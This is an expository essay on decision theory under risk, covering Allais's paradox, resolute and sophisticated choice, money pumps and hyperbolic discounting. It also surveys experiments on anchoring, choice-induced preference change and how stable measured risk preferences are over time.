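An agent that ranks every gamble from best to worst can still want to abandon its own plan halfway through if its preferences violate independence and a chance event falls between the plan and the choice. The urn example showed this on a small scale. Allais's original puzzle from 1953 has bigger prizes, and most of the debate about such agents refers to it. In the version in Johanna Thoma's survey *Decision Theory*, someone draws one of 100 tickets, and four gambles pay as follows.

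| Gamble | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| L2 | $1 million | $5 million | $0 |
| L3 | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |
| L4 | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Many people prefer L1 to L2 but prefer L4 to L3. As in the urn example, they take the certain prize when there is one and the bigger prize when there isn't, and no utility function fits both choices.

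### The choice after the draw

Now suppose the organiser reveals the result in two stages, and at first announces only whether the ticket is between 1 and 89. If it is, the game ends, and the agent gets $1 million in a generous version of the game or nothing in a stingy version. There is an 11% chance that the ticket is between 90 and 100. In that case, the agent chooses between $1 million for certain and a gamble that pays $5 million unless the ticket is number 100. The gamble now has a 10/11 chance of winning, or about 91%.

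In the generous game, a plan to take the million amounts to L1 and a plan to gamble amounts to L2. In the stingy game, the same two plans amount to L3 and L4. An agent with Allais's preferences therefore plans to take the million in the generous game and to gamble in the stingy one.

Once the organiser has announced that the ticket is above 89, the two games offer the same choice. An agent that considers only what can still happen will decide the same way in both, so it will break its plan in one of them. If it takes the million to avoid the risk of ending up with nothing, it keeps to its plan in the generous game and breaks it in the stingy one.

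The agent's outcome in the stingy game depends on how it handles its future choices. Suppose that before the draw it can pay $1,000 to have the organiser withdraw the option of a guaranteed million, and that it prefers L4 minus $1,000 to L3.

A naive agent starts on the best plan without asking whether it will carry it out. It sees no reason to pay, and if it reaches the choice, it takes the million. A sophisticated agent predicts what it will later choose and takes that choice as given. It knows that keeping both options amounts to holding L3, so it pays. A resolute agent carries out the plan it made, even if it would now prefer the million had it made no plan.

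| Agent | Pays $1,000 before the draw? | If the ticket is above 89 | Gamble it in effect holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | No | Takes the million | L3 |
| Sophisticated | Yes | Has only the gamble left | L4 less $1,000 |
| Resolute | No | Gambles | L4 |

The sophisticated agent might also pay to choose before it hears the announcement. Thoma notes that some theorists consider it irrational in itself to turn down free information. An expected-utility maximiser would make neither payment, because whichever option it prefers after the announcement, the gamble or the million, it already preferred the plan to take that option before the announcement.

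### Hammond's proof and Machina's reply

The economist Peter Hammond turned this kind of conflict into a general argument for expected utility. Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*, considers rules that specify the acceptable options at every choice in every possible decision tree. His argument rests mainly on two conditions:

- Consequentialism: if two trees make the same consequences possible, acceptable behaviour leads to the same consequences in both, whatever the shape of the trees.
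- Consistency: at any choice, the rule recommends what it would recommend if the rest of the tree were a new problem.

Together these conditions imply independence. Suppose an agent faces a decision tree in which it gets C with probability 1 − p and otherwise chooses between A and B. By consistency, the agent accepts A at that choice exactly when it would accept A in a fresh choice between A and B. By consequentialism, it accepts the plan of taking A exactly when it would accept pA + (1 − p)C in a single choice between that gamble and pB + (1 − p)C. So its preference between A and B must match its preference between the two gambles, as the independence axiom requires.

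The two conditions also exclude cycles. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and finds A acceptable when all three are available. It can either take B at once or go on to a choice between A and C. Consequentialism implies that going on and taking A is acceptable, but consistency implies that the agent accepts only C at the later choice. If the agent instead finds B or C acceptable among the three, a corresponding decision tree leads to the same contradiction. Hammond adds continuity to derive expected utility.

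His conditions concern behaviour, so an agent that fills the gaps in its judgements by a fixed rule could satisfy them. A commenter under a 2026 summary of *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility* makes a similar point, that the theorem lets us describe an agent's behaviour with complete preferences but doesn't settle whether the agent should compare its options that way. An agent that follows the Caprice Rule, however, violates consistency, since it may refuse an option solely because of something it turned down earlier.

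The economist Mark Machina also rejects consistency. According to Thoma, Machina argues in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (1989) that treating the rest of a tree as a new problem is so close to independence that nobody who doubts independence has a reason to accept it. He holds that the risks an agent has already run may properly affect its later preferences. An agent that reaches the choice in the stingy game has already run an 89% risk of getting nothing. If it still evaluates its options as parts of L3 and L4, it still wants to gamble. In the generous game it evaluates them as parts of L1 and L2, and wants the million. In both games it keeps to its plan without having to force itself.

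Machina's best-known example is a mother with one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than hand it to one of them. The coin lands heads, so Abigail wins. The mother now prefers to give Abigail the treat, which seems reasonable. If she considered only what lay ahead, she would prefer another toss, and then another after that.

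Gustafsson replies in *Money-Pump Arguments* that the mother cares about fairness, so Abigail getting the treat after a fair toss is a different outcome from Abigail getting it because her mother picked her. Once we describe the outcomes that way, the mother's preference depends only on outcomes she can still bring about, so the example doesn't support Machina's general view.

It is less clear that redescription can deal with Allais's puzzle. Thoma compares it with a choice between two lotteries that each offer a 99% chance of a trip to Venice. The consolation prize is a film about Venice in one and a dull evening at home in the other. Many people who would normally enjoy the film choose the lottery with the dull evening, because the film would remind them of the trip they had missed. Their disappointment is part of the outcome, and including it in the description removes the violation of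 independence.

Some people may prefer L1 to L2 for the same sort of reason: winning nothing would hurt more after they had passed up a certain million. They could be expected-utility maximisers who care about more than money, and an experimenter could check this by measuring their disappointment separately. But Thoma cites an extensive argument by Michael Weber that disappointment and regret cannot explain the puzzle away. Someone might want it to be certain that she gets a million, not just to feel certain. That certainty is a property of all 100 tickets together, so it can't be part of the prize on any one of them.

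### A fixed rule in a changed situation

Before the announcement in the stingy game, the agent wants to gamble if it gets the chance. Afterwards, unless it reasons as Machina suggests, it wants the million. This change is a response to news rather than drift, because the agent has learned that the ticket is above 89, which raises the gamble's chance of paying $5 million from 10% to 91%.

An expected-utility maximiser would not reverse on hearing the same news, so the reversal depends on both the news and the agent's way of ranking gambles. But that ranking can stay the same over time. If an experimenter asked the agent every month to choose between a guaranteed $1 million and a 10/11 chance of $5 million, it would always take the million, and if she ran the whole stingy game each month, it would always change its mind at the same point.

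Machina's agent also applies a fixed rule, and its preferences about the game stay the same from start to finish. The two agents differ in order sensitivity. A naive agent picks L4 if it chooses before the announcement and takes the million if it chooses afterwards, whereas Machina's agent gambles either way, as does a resolute agent.

Under Machina's rule, however, the agent has to remember which game it is playing. The generous and stingy games look identical after the announcement, so an agent that has forgotten can't tell which option it prefers. The agent also has to know how far back to look, because any real agent has run many other risks before the game began. If all of them count, its preferences about the game may depend on its whole life. Otherwise, it needs a way to decide where the present gamble started.

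### What one part of a plan is worth

The philosopher Lara Buchak defends a theory on which Allais's preferences can be rational. She holds that an agent may care about features of a gamble as a whole, such as how bad its worst result is, and not only about the average utility of its results. Her risk-weighted theory keeps a utility function u over outcomes and adds a risk function r. Suppose a gamble yields Y with probability p and otherwise a worse outcome X. Its value is

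u(X) + r(p) × (u(Y) − u(X)).

If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², the agent gives less weight to the chance of doing better than the worst result than expected utility does. With more than two outcomes, the agent starts with the utility of the worst and adds each further improvement in utility, weighted by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well.

Take r(p) = p² and utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for nothing, $1 million and $5 million. L1 is worth 1, and L2 is worth 0.99² + 0.10² = 0.9901. L3 is worth 0.11² = 0.0121, and L4 is worth 0.10² × 2 = 0.02. The agent therefore prefers L1 to L2 and L4 to L3, as in Allais's puzzle. After the announcement, the gamble is worth (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, while the million is worth 1. If the agent considers only what can still happen, it gambles, which breaks its plan in the generous game but follows its plan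 in the stingy one.

The philosopher R. A. Briggs objects that parts of a plan have no stable utility for such an agent. Suppose we replace the later gamble with a sure prize that leaves the value of the whole plan unchanged. In the stingy game, where the plan is worth 0.02, the prize must have a utility of 1.65. In the generous game, where the plan is worth 0.9901, it must have a utility of only 0.95. The same gamble on the same 11 tickets is therefore better than a million in the stingy game and worse than a million in the generous one.

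An expected-utility maximiser can work out the value of a gamble once and reuse that value in any plan that contains the gamble. This helps because nobody can think through every consequence of a decision. Thoma uses the example of deciding whether to spend a year living on a boat. In a simple analysis, "life on a boat, no storm damage" is one outcome, although it covers many further uncertainties about money, friends and the weather. An agent that follows Buchak's theory can't reliably assign one number to that year without considering what else might have happened.

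Buchak concedes that losing the shortcut is a drawback but denies that it makes the agent irrational. If an agent is allowed to care about a gamble as a whole, the contribution of one part will depend on the rest. According to Thoma, Buchak argues that at least one of two responses to choices in several stages is defensible. The agent can accept that the shape of the decision tree affects where it ends up, as a sophisticated agent does, or it can stop treating the rest of the tree as a new problem, as a resolute agent does.

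Briggs objects that the agent's valuation of the gamble varies from plan to plan, but a valuation that varies this way can still be stable over time. Both u and r stayed fixed throughout the calculation. For as long as it exists, the agent could value the gamble at 1.65 in every stingy game and 0.95 in every generous one.

### Can an agent stick to its plan?

Even a sophisticated agent can suffer a sure loss if it has Allais's preferences. *Money-Pump Arguments* describes such a pump, given here with illustrative fees. The agent will hold gamble L3 if a coin lands heads and L2 if it lands tails. Before the toss, a trader offers to end all trading for a $1,000 fee. If the agent refuses, he will offer after the toss to replace L3 with L4, or L2 with L1, for $2,000 in either case.

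The agent prefers L4 to L3 and L1 to L2, and we can assume it would pay the $2,000. But an even chance of L3 or L2 and an even chance of L4 or L1 both give a 5% chance of $5 million, a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of nothing. A sophisticated agent foresees that if it refuses the first offer, it will end up paying $2,000 for the chances it already has. It therefore pays the $1,000, although it could have kept its original gamble for free by refusing every offer.

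A resolute agent refuses every offer and loses nothing, but Gustafsson doesn't think this shows that its preferences are rational. Suppose the coin lands heads and the trader offers L4 for $2,000. If the agent still prefers to swap, all things considered, then refusing means choosing against its own preference, which he regards as irrational. The agent made its plan to avoid a loss before the toss. That reason no longer applies, because the only alternative to following the plan is now something the agent prefers.

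If the agent changed its preferences when it made the plan, so that it no longer wants to swap, Gustafsson takes this as a concession, since preferences that an agent must give up to avoid a loss still look irrational. This version of resolute choice also makes preferences least stable, because the agent would want different things after making a plan without having learned anything new about its options. If the plan instead makes it impossible for the agent to swap, then the agent had an extra option at the start, like Odysseus, who could have himself tied to the mast before he sailed past the Sirens. The original problem contained no such option, and a trader could charge for it.

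The agent might instead value keeping to its plans, or not being exploited, as an end in itself. Gustafsson treats Machina's approach as a view of this type. He replies that a past decision is not in itself a reason to do anything, and that the chance to keep the original gamble for free is by then a sunk cost. This reply is the most debatable of the four, since people seem to value being able to rely on their own plans.

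His objections concern whether resolute choice can justify an agent's preferences, not whether it works, so he isn't worried by evidence that people don't let traders pump them for money indefinitely. An agent that follows its plan against its present preference may be irrational by his standard, but it loses no money and its preferences needn't change. Allais's preferences thus show that an agent can lack a utility function and still have preferences as constant as any expected-utility maximiser's.

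### A utility function that changes with the date

The reverse is also possible. An agent can satisfy all four axioms at every moment and still reverse its preferences just because time has passed. Suppose an agent values a sum x that it will receive in t days at

x/(1 + t),

and always picks the gamble with the highest expected value by this formula. It values 50 now at 50 and 80 tomorrow at 80/2 = 40, so it takes the 50. But it values 50 in ten days at 50/11, or about 4.5, and 80 in eleven days at 80/12, or about 6.7, so from that distance it would rather wait for the 80. If it simply lets ten days go by, the distant choice turns into the immediate one and the agent takes the 50.

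The table follows one pair of payments, 50 on day 10 and 80 on day 11. The last two columns show their values for an agent that discounts at a constant rate, multiplying the value by 0.9 for each day of delay.

| Today | 50, by x/(1 + t) | 80, by x/(1 + t) | 50, constant rate | 80, constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 4.5 | 6.7 | 17.4 | 25.1 |
| Day 5 | 8.3 | 11.4 | 29.5 | 42.5 |
| Day 9 | 25.0 | 26.7 | 45.0 | 64.8 |
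| Day 10 | 50.0 | 40.0 | 50.0 | 72.0 |

Discounting at a constant rate never produces a reversal. If each day of delay multiplies the value by d, the agent values the two payments at 50dᵗ and 80dᵗ⁺¹, where t is the number of days until the 50 arrives. The second value is 1.6d times the first whatever t is, so the agent always waits for the 80 if d is above 0.625 and always takes the 50 if d is below it. With x/(1 + t), the comparison does depend on t, and the preference reverses 16 hours before the 50 arrives.

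Paul Samuelson proposed the constant-rate model in 1937. Thoma notes that preference reversals are common in people. Some researchers think the hyperbolic model associated with George Ainslie, which allows for reversals, describes ordinary decision-makers better. Theorists disagree about whether these reversals are always irrational.

The reversal on day 10 is drift in the sense used here, because the agent has received no news about either payment and always knew that day 10 would come. Yet its formula is as constant as the preferences in Allais's puzzle. If an experimenter asked on day 0 and again on day 10 whether the agent wanted 50 now or 80 tomorrow, she would get the same answer both times and conclude that its preferences were stable. To find the reversal, she would have to ask both times about payments on the same two dates.

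The drift can also cost the agent money, even though it maximises a utility function at every step. Suppose it is due to receive 50 on day 10. On day 0 it pays 1 to exchange this for 80 on day 11, since the exchange is worth about 2.1 to it. On day 10 a trader offers it 49 immediately for the 80 it is due the next day. It now values the 80 at only 40, so it accepts. It ends up with 49 on day 10, having already paid 1, when it could have had 50 that day without trading.

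The three ways of dealing with future choices apply here too. A naive agent plans to wait for the 80 but then takes the 50. A resolute agent waits. A sophisticated agent foresees on day 0 that it would otherwise take the 50, and pays to commit itself to waiting if the price is low enough. The economist Robert Strotz first described this strategy in 1956.

The usual argument that an expected-utility maximiser will protect its utility function fails for this agent. On day 0, it values its later self's choice at 4.5 and the alternative at 6.7. If it can rewrite itself then, it has a reason to permanently fix the relative weights it now gives to each date, 1/11 for day 10 and 1/12 for day 11, which would end the drift. But if its first chance to rewrite itself comes on day 10, it will fix weights that favour the 50, so the preferences it ends up with depend on when it gets that chance.

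Defenders of utility functions can reply that they always meant a single function over dated payments, which the agent keeps from day to day. By that standard, the agent that uses x/(1 + t) has a new function every day, so its drift is unsurprising. But the four axioms don't require an agent to keep one function. If that condition is added, an agent with Allais's preferences can meet the corresponding condition by keeping one ranking of whole gambles and remembering which gamble it is in.

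## Experiments on whether the order of choices changes what people prefer

Armstrong's unlosing agent ends up with a utility function because it stands by its earlier choices, and the order in which it receives offers determines which function. Thornley's agent can leave the gaps in its preferences unfilled. Psychologists and economists have tested which agent people resemble by giving them the same options from different starting points and checking whether any resulting difference in their preferences lasts.

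### Prices that begin with an accident

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, showed 55 business students six products, including a cordless keyboard, wine and Belgian chocolates. Each student first said whether they would buy each product at a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. They then stated the most they would pay for it. Either answer could lead to a real purchase, and the rules gave students no reason to misstate their maximum.

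Students with above-median numbers offered between 57% and 107% more than the others, depending on the product. For the keyboard, the fifth of students with the highest numbers offered $56 on average, and the fifth with the lowest offered $16. Each group had only 11 students, so the ratio between these averages is rough, but the number significantly affected offers for all six products. Still, more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard more than a cordless trackball, and the highly rated wine more than the ordinary one.

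Ariely and colleagues explain this with an example. Suppose a shopper knows only that an ordinary bottle of wine is worth between $5 and $30 to her, and someone asks whether she would buy it for $25. If she says yes, she will also pay $25 for a rarer bottle, and from then on she will value both above $25. If she says no, she will value the ordinary bottle below $25.

Her range of $5 to $30 is a gap in her preferences between wine and money, and her first answer closes part of it. Ariely and colleagues point out that someone who remembered all their choices and accepted transitivity would never violate it. This is close to a description of the unlosing agent. An economist who saw only her later choices could fit a utility function to them without noticing that it depended on her social security number.

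Psychologists call a preference "constructed" if a person forms it while answering a question. In one of their examples, one political candidate would bring 1,000 jobs to the district, and a second would bring 5,000 but has a conviction for drunk driving. People favour the first when they assess the candidates separately, presumably because a number of jobs is hard to judge on its own, but favour the second when they compare the two side by side.

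Students could value keyboards and wine by recalling what they had paid for similar things, so Ariely and colleagues switched to something with no clear market price, an unpleasant high-pitched sound. They played it to 132 people, then asked one group whether they would hypothetically listen again for 10 cents and another whether they would for 50 cents. A third group got neither question. Everyone then stated the smallest payment they would accept to hear the sound for 10, 30 or 60 seconds. The average was 60 cents in the 50-cent group, 40 cents in the 10-cent group and 44 cents in the third group. All three groups asked for more money for longer sounds.

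In the next experiment, 90 students heard sounds ten times as long, and the first price came from their social security numbers. Some priced the shortest sound first and others the longest.

| Length of sound | Average price, shortest first | Average price, longest first |
|---|---|---|
| 100 seconds | $3.78 | $2.01 |
| 300 seconds | $5.56 | $3.65 |
| 600 seconds | $7.15 | $5.16 |

The two groups of students received the same three offers in different orders. The group that began with the shortest sound opened at $3.78, and the group that began with the longest opened at $5.16, not much more for a sound six times as long. Each group then adjusted from its opening price, and the students who began with the shortest sound asked for nearly $2 more than the other group for every length.

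The order and the social security number changed the price the students put on the sound, but not how annoying they found it compared with events such as missing a bus. The effect also occurs without money. Ariely and colleagues asked 59 people to choose between the sound and a drink of vinegar mixed with Gatorade. Those whose first question mentioned one minute of the sound would put up with an average of 82 seconds of it to avoid the drink, compared with 162 seconds for those whose first question mentioned three minutes.

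Later experiments found smaller effects. In 2012, Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis tried the same manipulation and found very weak effects with common products and none with lotteries. In 2014, Maniadis and two other colleagues repeated the experiment with the sound and again found a much weaker effect than the original. The gap between $16 and $56 is therefore not a reliable estimate of how far a first number usually moves a price. Most of the original sound experiments lasted only about 25 minutes, so they show that people stay consistent with an accidental price for that long, but not whether they still do a week later.

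The experiments also varied the number people saw, rather than the choice they made. Ariely and colleagues do not explain why later prices move towards the first number, and this may happen whether or not people commit to anything. The unlosing agent is bound only by its choices, so the experiments are consistent with its procedure but do not confirm it.

### Does experience uncover a preference or form one?

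Some economists hold that people have stable tastes but have to discover them by consuming things. Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021), in *Does choice change preferences?*, trace this view to Charles Plott's 1996 work. A rival view is that experience shapes preferences, pulling them towards the prices and choices people happen to encounter. Both views allow a first answer to be arbitrary. But groups with different starting points should move closer together with experience if people are discovering their tastes, whereas they can stay apart indefinitely if experience is shaping those tastes.

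In the first sound experiment, each person stated nine prices, three for each length of sound, and heard the sound again whenever a randomly drawn price was high enough. Stated prices fell after the first three rounds by about as much in every group, and the difference between the 10-cent and 50-cent groups did not shrink.

Ariely and colleagues then divided 53 students into eight groups and held nine auctions in each. The three lowest bidders had to listen to the sound, and each received the fourth-lowest bid as payment. Before the auctions, about half the groups had answered a question about listening for 10 cents, and the rest a question about listening for $1. For a 60-second sound, the average bid was 67 cents after the first question and $2.11 after the second. Bids within each group moved closer together from round to round, but the groups asked about $1 kept bidding more than the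 groups asked about 10 cents.

This result favours the shaping view. All the students had heard the sound before they bid, so they had little left to discover about it, and they could learn from the other bids on the board only what people with the same starting point were asking. A defender of discovered preferences could reply that nine rounds are too few. Everyone in these groups had also answered the same opening question, whereas real markets bring together people with different histories.

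Another experiment tested whether the first number matters more than later ones. The researchers gave 44 students three different but similarly unpleasant sounds, paired with questions about 10, 50 and 90 cents in rising or falling order. If the students took the numbers as information about what the sounds were worth, the order should not have mattered once they had seen all three.

| Sound priced | Numbers rising (10, 50, 90 cents) | Numbers falling (90, 50, 10 cents) |
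|---|---|---|
| First | 33.5 cents | 72.8 cents |
| Second | 43.5 cents | 63.2 cents |
| Third | 45.3 cents | 63.1 cents |

At the end, the first number still had more influence than the most recent one. But the difference between the groups had fallen from 39 cents to 18 cents, so later experience had weakened the first number's effect.

Each view could be right about different preferences. The students seem to have already had a ranking of the annoyances, since neither accident changed it, but they seem to have made up their prices and then kept to them. In *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, Ariely and colleagues go further and question whether people reliably know if a familiar activity is pleasant. If they do not, we cannot assume that voluntary trade makes them better off.

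### How fixed preferences can appear to change

Researchers have also tested whether choosing something makes a person like it more. In 1956, the psychologist Jack Brehm introduced the free-choice design, which became the standard method. People rate a set of items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate the whole set again. The chosen item's rating usually rises and the rejected item's rating usually falls. Psychologists add the rise and the fall together and call the total the spread.

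Researchers have commonly explained the spread by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding attitudes that conflict with one's behaviour (Lee and Holyoak, 2023). Someone who gives up a poster with attractive features can ease the discomfort by liking the poster less. If this explanation is right, choosing between two nearly equal options creates a new preference, as the argument for drift requires.

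*How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (Chen and Risen, 2010) showed that the design can produce a spread even if nobody's preferences change. Suppose 100 people each rate posters A and B 7 out of 10. Their ratings are imprecise, and 50 of them actually like A at 8 and B at 6, while the other 50 like A at 6 and B at 8.

1. Each person chooses between the posters and takes the one she likes more.
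2. Everyone rates the posters again, this time accurately, so the chosen poster gets an 8 and the rejected one a 6.
3. The experimenter sees that the chosen poster has gone up by 1 and the rejected one has gone down by 1, and records a spread of 2.

The spread appears because the experimenter sorted the posters into "chosen" and "rejected" using people's choices, which already reflected what they liked. Without that sorting, both posters would have averaged 7 again. If a quarter of the people had mistakenly taken the poster they liked less, the spread would have been 1, and if everyone had tossed a coin, it would have been 0.

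The same problem affects experiments that measure a second choice. Egan, Santos and Bloom (2007) let four-year-olds choose between two of three stickers they liked equally, then offered them the rejected sticker or the third one. The children took the rejected sticker 37% of the time, compared with 53% in a comparison group that had made no first choice. It looks as if rejecting a sticker made the children like it less.

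But a child may have slight preferences among the stickers that her rating did not pick up. If the stickers are A, B and C, there are six possible rankings. Once she chooses A over B, only ABC, ACB and CAB remain. C is above B in two of these three, so she should choose B over C about a third of the time even if her preferences never change. The observed 37% is close to that.

Chen and Risen tested their explanation by changing when people made the choice. They asked 80 students to rank 15 art prints twice and to choose between the prints they had first ranked seventh and ninth. Half the students chose before the second ranking, and the print they chose rose an average of 2.20 places relative to the other. The other half chose after the second ranking, so the choice could not have affected it, but the print they would later choose still rose an average of 1.75 places relative to the other.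 The difference between the two groups was not significant.

In a second study, 100 students knew they would receive the print they chose. The spread was 1.94 places when the choice came between the rankings and 0.94 when it came afterwards. This difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* finds that Chen and Risen's general theorem is incorrect as stated, though part of it can be recovered. The two studies do not rely on the theorem, since they found a spread before participants had made any choice.

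### What remains after the correction

Researchers have used two main methods to remove the artefact. Chen and Risen's measures the spread when the choice comes last and subtracts it. The other uses choices that do not reflect people's preferences. Sharot and colleagues (2010) told people that the names of two holiday destinations would flash on a screen for two milliseconds, and asked them to pick one. The screen showed only nonsense letters. People then gave higher ratings to the destination they believed they had picked, but not when a computer picked for them.

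Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, combined four studies with corrected designs and found an average effect of d = 0.26 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.42), where d is the difference between conditions in standard deviations. An earlier meta-analysis without the correction had found 0.61. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, analyzed 43 studies with 2,191 people and found a corrected effect of 0.40 (0.32 to 0.49), with no evidence that selective publication had produced the result. If two groups of normally distributed scores differ by 0.40 standard deviations, a random member of the higher group scores higher than a random member of the lower one about 61% of the time.

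These results support a real but modest effect of choice on preference, though not every experiment finds one. *Do Choices Affect Preferences?* reports no evidence of change in an experiment where people had been specifically asked to compare the items. This would make sense if choosing affects preferences mainly by making people compare options they had not yet compared. But the experiment could also have missed a small effect by chance.

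There is less evidence that the changes last. Sharot and colleagues (2012) asked people to rate the items again three years after choosing between them. To control for the artefact, they used other choices that people made only after the three-year rating. Izuma and Murayama doubt that this control works over such a long interval, because choices made three years apart may contain different amounts of random error. They also note that Sharot and colleagues reported a significant difference between the two conditions on the first day but not after three years.

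Some agents forget their past choices, such as an unlosing agent that loses its record, so it matters whether the effect outlasts memory of the choice. Lieberman and colleagues (2001) found a spread even in patients with amnesia, which suggests that choosing had changed the preferences themselves. But they used the uncorrected design, which, as Izuma and Murayama point out, can produce a spread before any choice has been made.

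A large replication has cast doubt on a related finding. In a typical "induced compliance" experiment, people who freely agree to write an essay against their own opinion afterwards move towards the essay's position more than people who had no choice. Vaidis and Sleegers (2024) report in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* that many laboratories tried and failed to reproduce this. Sleegers (2024) says in *When Replication Fails* that the failure does not disprove dissonance theory, since the goal was to test one method.

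*From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control* reanalysed the same data using people's reports of how free they had felt, and found that attitude change did depend on a combination of felt freedom and writing against one's opinion. However, the experiment did not randomly assign those feelings, so people who felt free may have differed from the others to begin with, just as people who choose different posters do. The failed replication weakens the usual explanation of why choices change preferences more than it weakens the evidence that they do, because the corrected free-choice experiments do not depend on that explanation.

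### Choices with nothing to learn from

Choosing may also change preferences when the choice is obvious and reveals nothing about them. Alós-Ferrer and Granic tested this in a preregistered online experiment with real payments. One of their lotteries, a, paid £4.70 with a 32% chance and £1.50 otherwise. They first offered it against a lottery c that was plainly better or worse, for example because the chance of £4.70 was five percentage points higher or lower. They randomly assigned each person a better or worse c, so they controlled who chose a and who rejected it without deceiving anyone.

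Everyone then chose between a and a new lottery b, which paid £3.70 with a 38% chance and £1.70 otherwise. There were eight such sets of lotteries. If choosing a lottery makes people like it more, those who had chosen a in the first stage should have favoured it in the second.

People who had chosen the a lotteries earlier took them about as often as people who had rejected them, an average of 6.05 times out of 8 compared with 6.02. These averages cover 586 people, after Alós-Ferrer and Granic excluded 132 who had picked a plainly worse lottery at least once. They had planned for 650 people, to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, so they could have missed a smaller effect.

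The result is evidence against a general tendency to like whatever one has chosen, at least with simple gambles. It is weaker evidence about agents that fill gaps in their preferences by choosing. Any utility function that favours more money supports the same choice between lottery a and one that is plainly worse or better. If an unlosing agent had taken part and its record contained only such functions, the first stage would have removed none of them, so its later choices would not have changed either. Testing whether people fill gaps this way would require real trade-offs in the first stage, with chance deciding which option each person takes. Alós-Ferrer and Granic regard the problem of studying such choices with real economic stakes as unsolved.

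## How stable measured preferences are, and whether consistent choosers are more stable

Most of the experiments with first prices and free choices lasted a single session, so they cannot show how preferences change over years. Other researchers have asked the same people the same questions about risk and patience months or years apart. They usually report a retest correlation, which is 1 if everyone keeps their position relative to everyone else, and 0 if a person's first answer does not help predict the second. The correlation does not measure changes that everyone shares. If a recession made everyone more cautious by the same amount, the correlation would still be 1.

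### Asking the same people again

*A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combined data from 33 long-running panels with 579,114 respondents. The panels contained 358 different measures of willingness to take risks, which fall into three types.

| Type of measure | Example | Reliability | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
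| Propensity | Asking whether someone is generally willing to take risks | 0.61 | 0.52 to 0.70 |
| Frequency | Asking how many alcoholic drinks someone had in the past week | 0.60 | 0.42 to 0.78 |
| Behavioural | Counting risky choices in a series of lotteries | 0.25 | 0.17 to 0.34 |

Reliability here is the share of the differences between people that is not due to random error. It is roughly the correlation we would expect if people retook the test immediately, before their preferences could change. Over longer intervals, the correlations fall substantially for the first two types and less for the behavioural measures.

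When decision theorists talk about preferences, they usually have in mind choices between gambles, which are the hardest to reproduce. The most reliable measure was how much people smoke, at 0.91, but smoking reflects addiction as well as a taste for risk. The measures also correlate weakly with one another, at 0.17 on average for two measures of risk preference and about 0.1 or less for measures of different types. Poor reliability explained less than 1% of the variation in how well the measures agreed, so the measures may capture different things.

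*Stability of Experimental and Survey Measures of Risk, Time, and Social Preferences* (Chuang and Schechter, 2015), an older review, found that retest correlations in studies with at least 100 observations ranged from 0.13 to 0.55 for risk and from 0.09 to 0.68 for time. The highest correlation for risk came from 109 business students retested after three weeks, and the lowest from 666 Italian investors retested after two years. But the correlation was still 0.48 among 489 Swedish twins after a year, and the review found no general tendency for longer intervals to give lower correlations. The true correlations may be lower than the published ones, since researchers who find no correlation are less likely to write up the result.

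Chuang and Schechter also retested villagers in rural Paraguay. They asked the same hypothetical questions about gambles in 2007 and 2009, and a person's answers in 2007 did not predict their answers in 2009. Answers about patience were more stable, though the data were too noisy for a precise estimate. Answers about how far people trusted their neighbours were much more stable than either.

A low retest correlation is weak evidence that preferences have changed, because measurement error also lowers it. If a test has a reliability of 0.25, people whose preferences never change will still have a retest correlation of only 0.25. Chuang and Schechter point out, in discussing trust, that the length of the interval helps to separate the two explanations. Correlations should fall as time passes if preferences change with recent experience, but should be about equally low after a month and after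 five years if the problem is random error. By this standard, the fall in correlations that Bagaïni and colleagues found for self-reported risk-taking suggests some real change, while most of the instability in lottery choices looks like error.

### After a crash, a war or a flood

Large shocks might change preferences more than ordinary life does. In *Depression Babies*, Malmendier and Nagel asked whether Americans who have lived through poor stock-market returns take fewer financial risks. They used household surveys from 1964 to 2007 that recorded people's stated willingness to take financial risks, whether they owned stocks, whether they owned bonds, and the share of their liquid wealth in stocks. For each household, they calculated the returns on stocks and bonds in every year since the head of the household was born, and estimated from the data how much weight to give each year.

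People who had experienced higher stock returns were more willing to take financial risks and more likely to own stocks, and stock owners among them put more of their money into stocks. The comparison held age, wealth, income and survey year constant. Bond returns affected only bond ownership, and stock returns affected only stock measures, which counts against the explanation that good returns make people richer and therefore more willing to take risks.

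Malmendier and Nagel illustrate the size of the effect with the crash of 2008, when American stocks lost about 36% after inflation, compared with a gain of 8.2% in an average year. For a 30-year-old in 2009, the 2008 return has a weight of 6.7%, so this 44.2-point gap lowers the average return she has experienced by about 3 percentage points. Based on the estimates, this makes people her age about 6 percentage points less likely to own stocks; only about 20% of them owned stocks in 2007. The weight falls to 3.8% by the time she is 40 and to 1.7% by the time she is 60.

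Under this weighting, a 60-year-old gives a crash from the previous year about twice as much weight as one from when she was 29, so two people who had lived through the same returns in opposite orders would take different amounts of risk. *Macroeconomic Experiences and Risk Taking of Euro Area Households* (Ampudia and Ehrmann, 2015) found a similar effect of past returns in Europe, with somewhat less weight on distant years than in the United States.

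This is preference drift only if the crash changes people's taste for risk and not just their expectations about stocks. Malmendier and Nagel do not try to separate the two, but the published version of *Depression Babies* reports that people who have experienced low stock returns are also more pessimistic about future returns, so beliefs seem to account for at least part of the effect.

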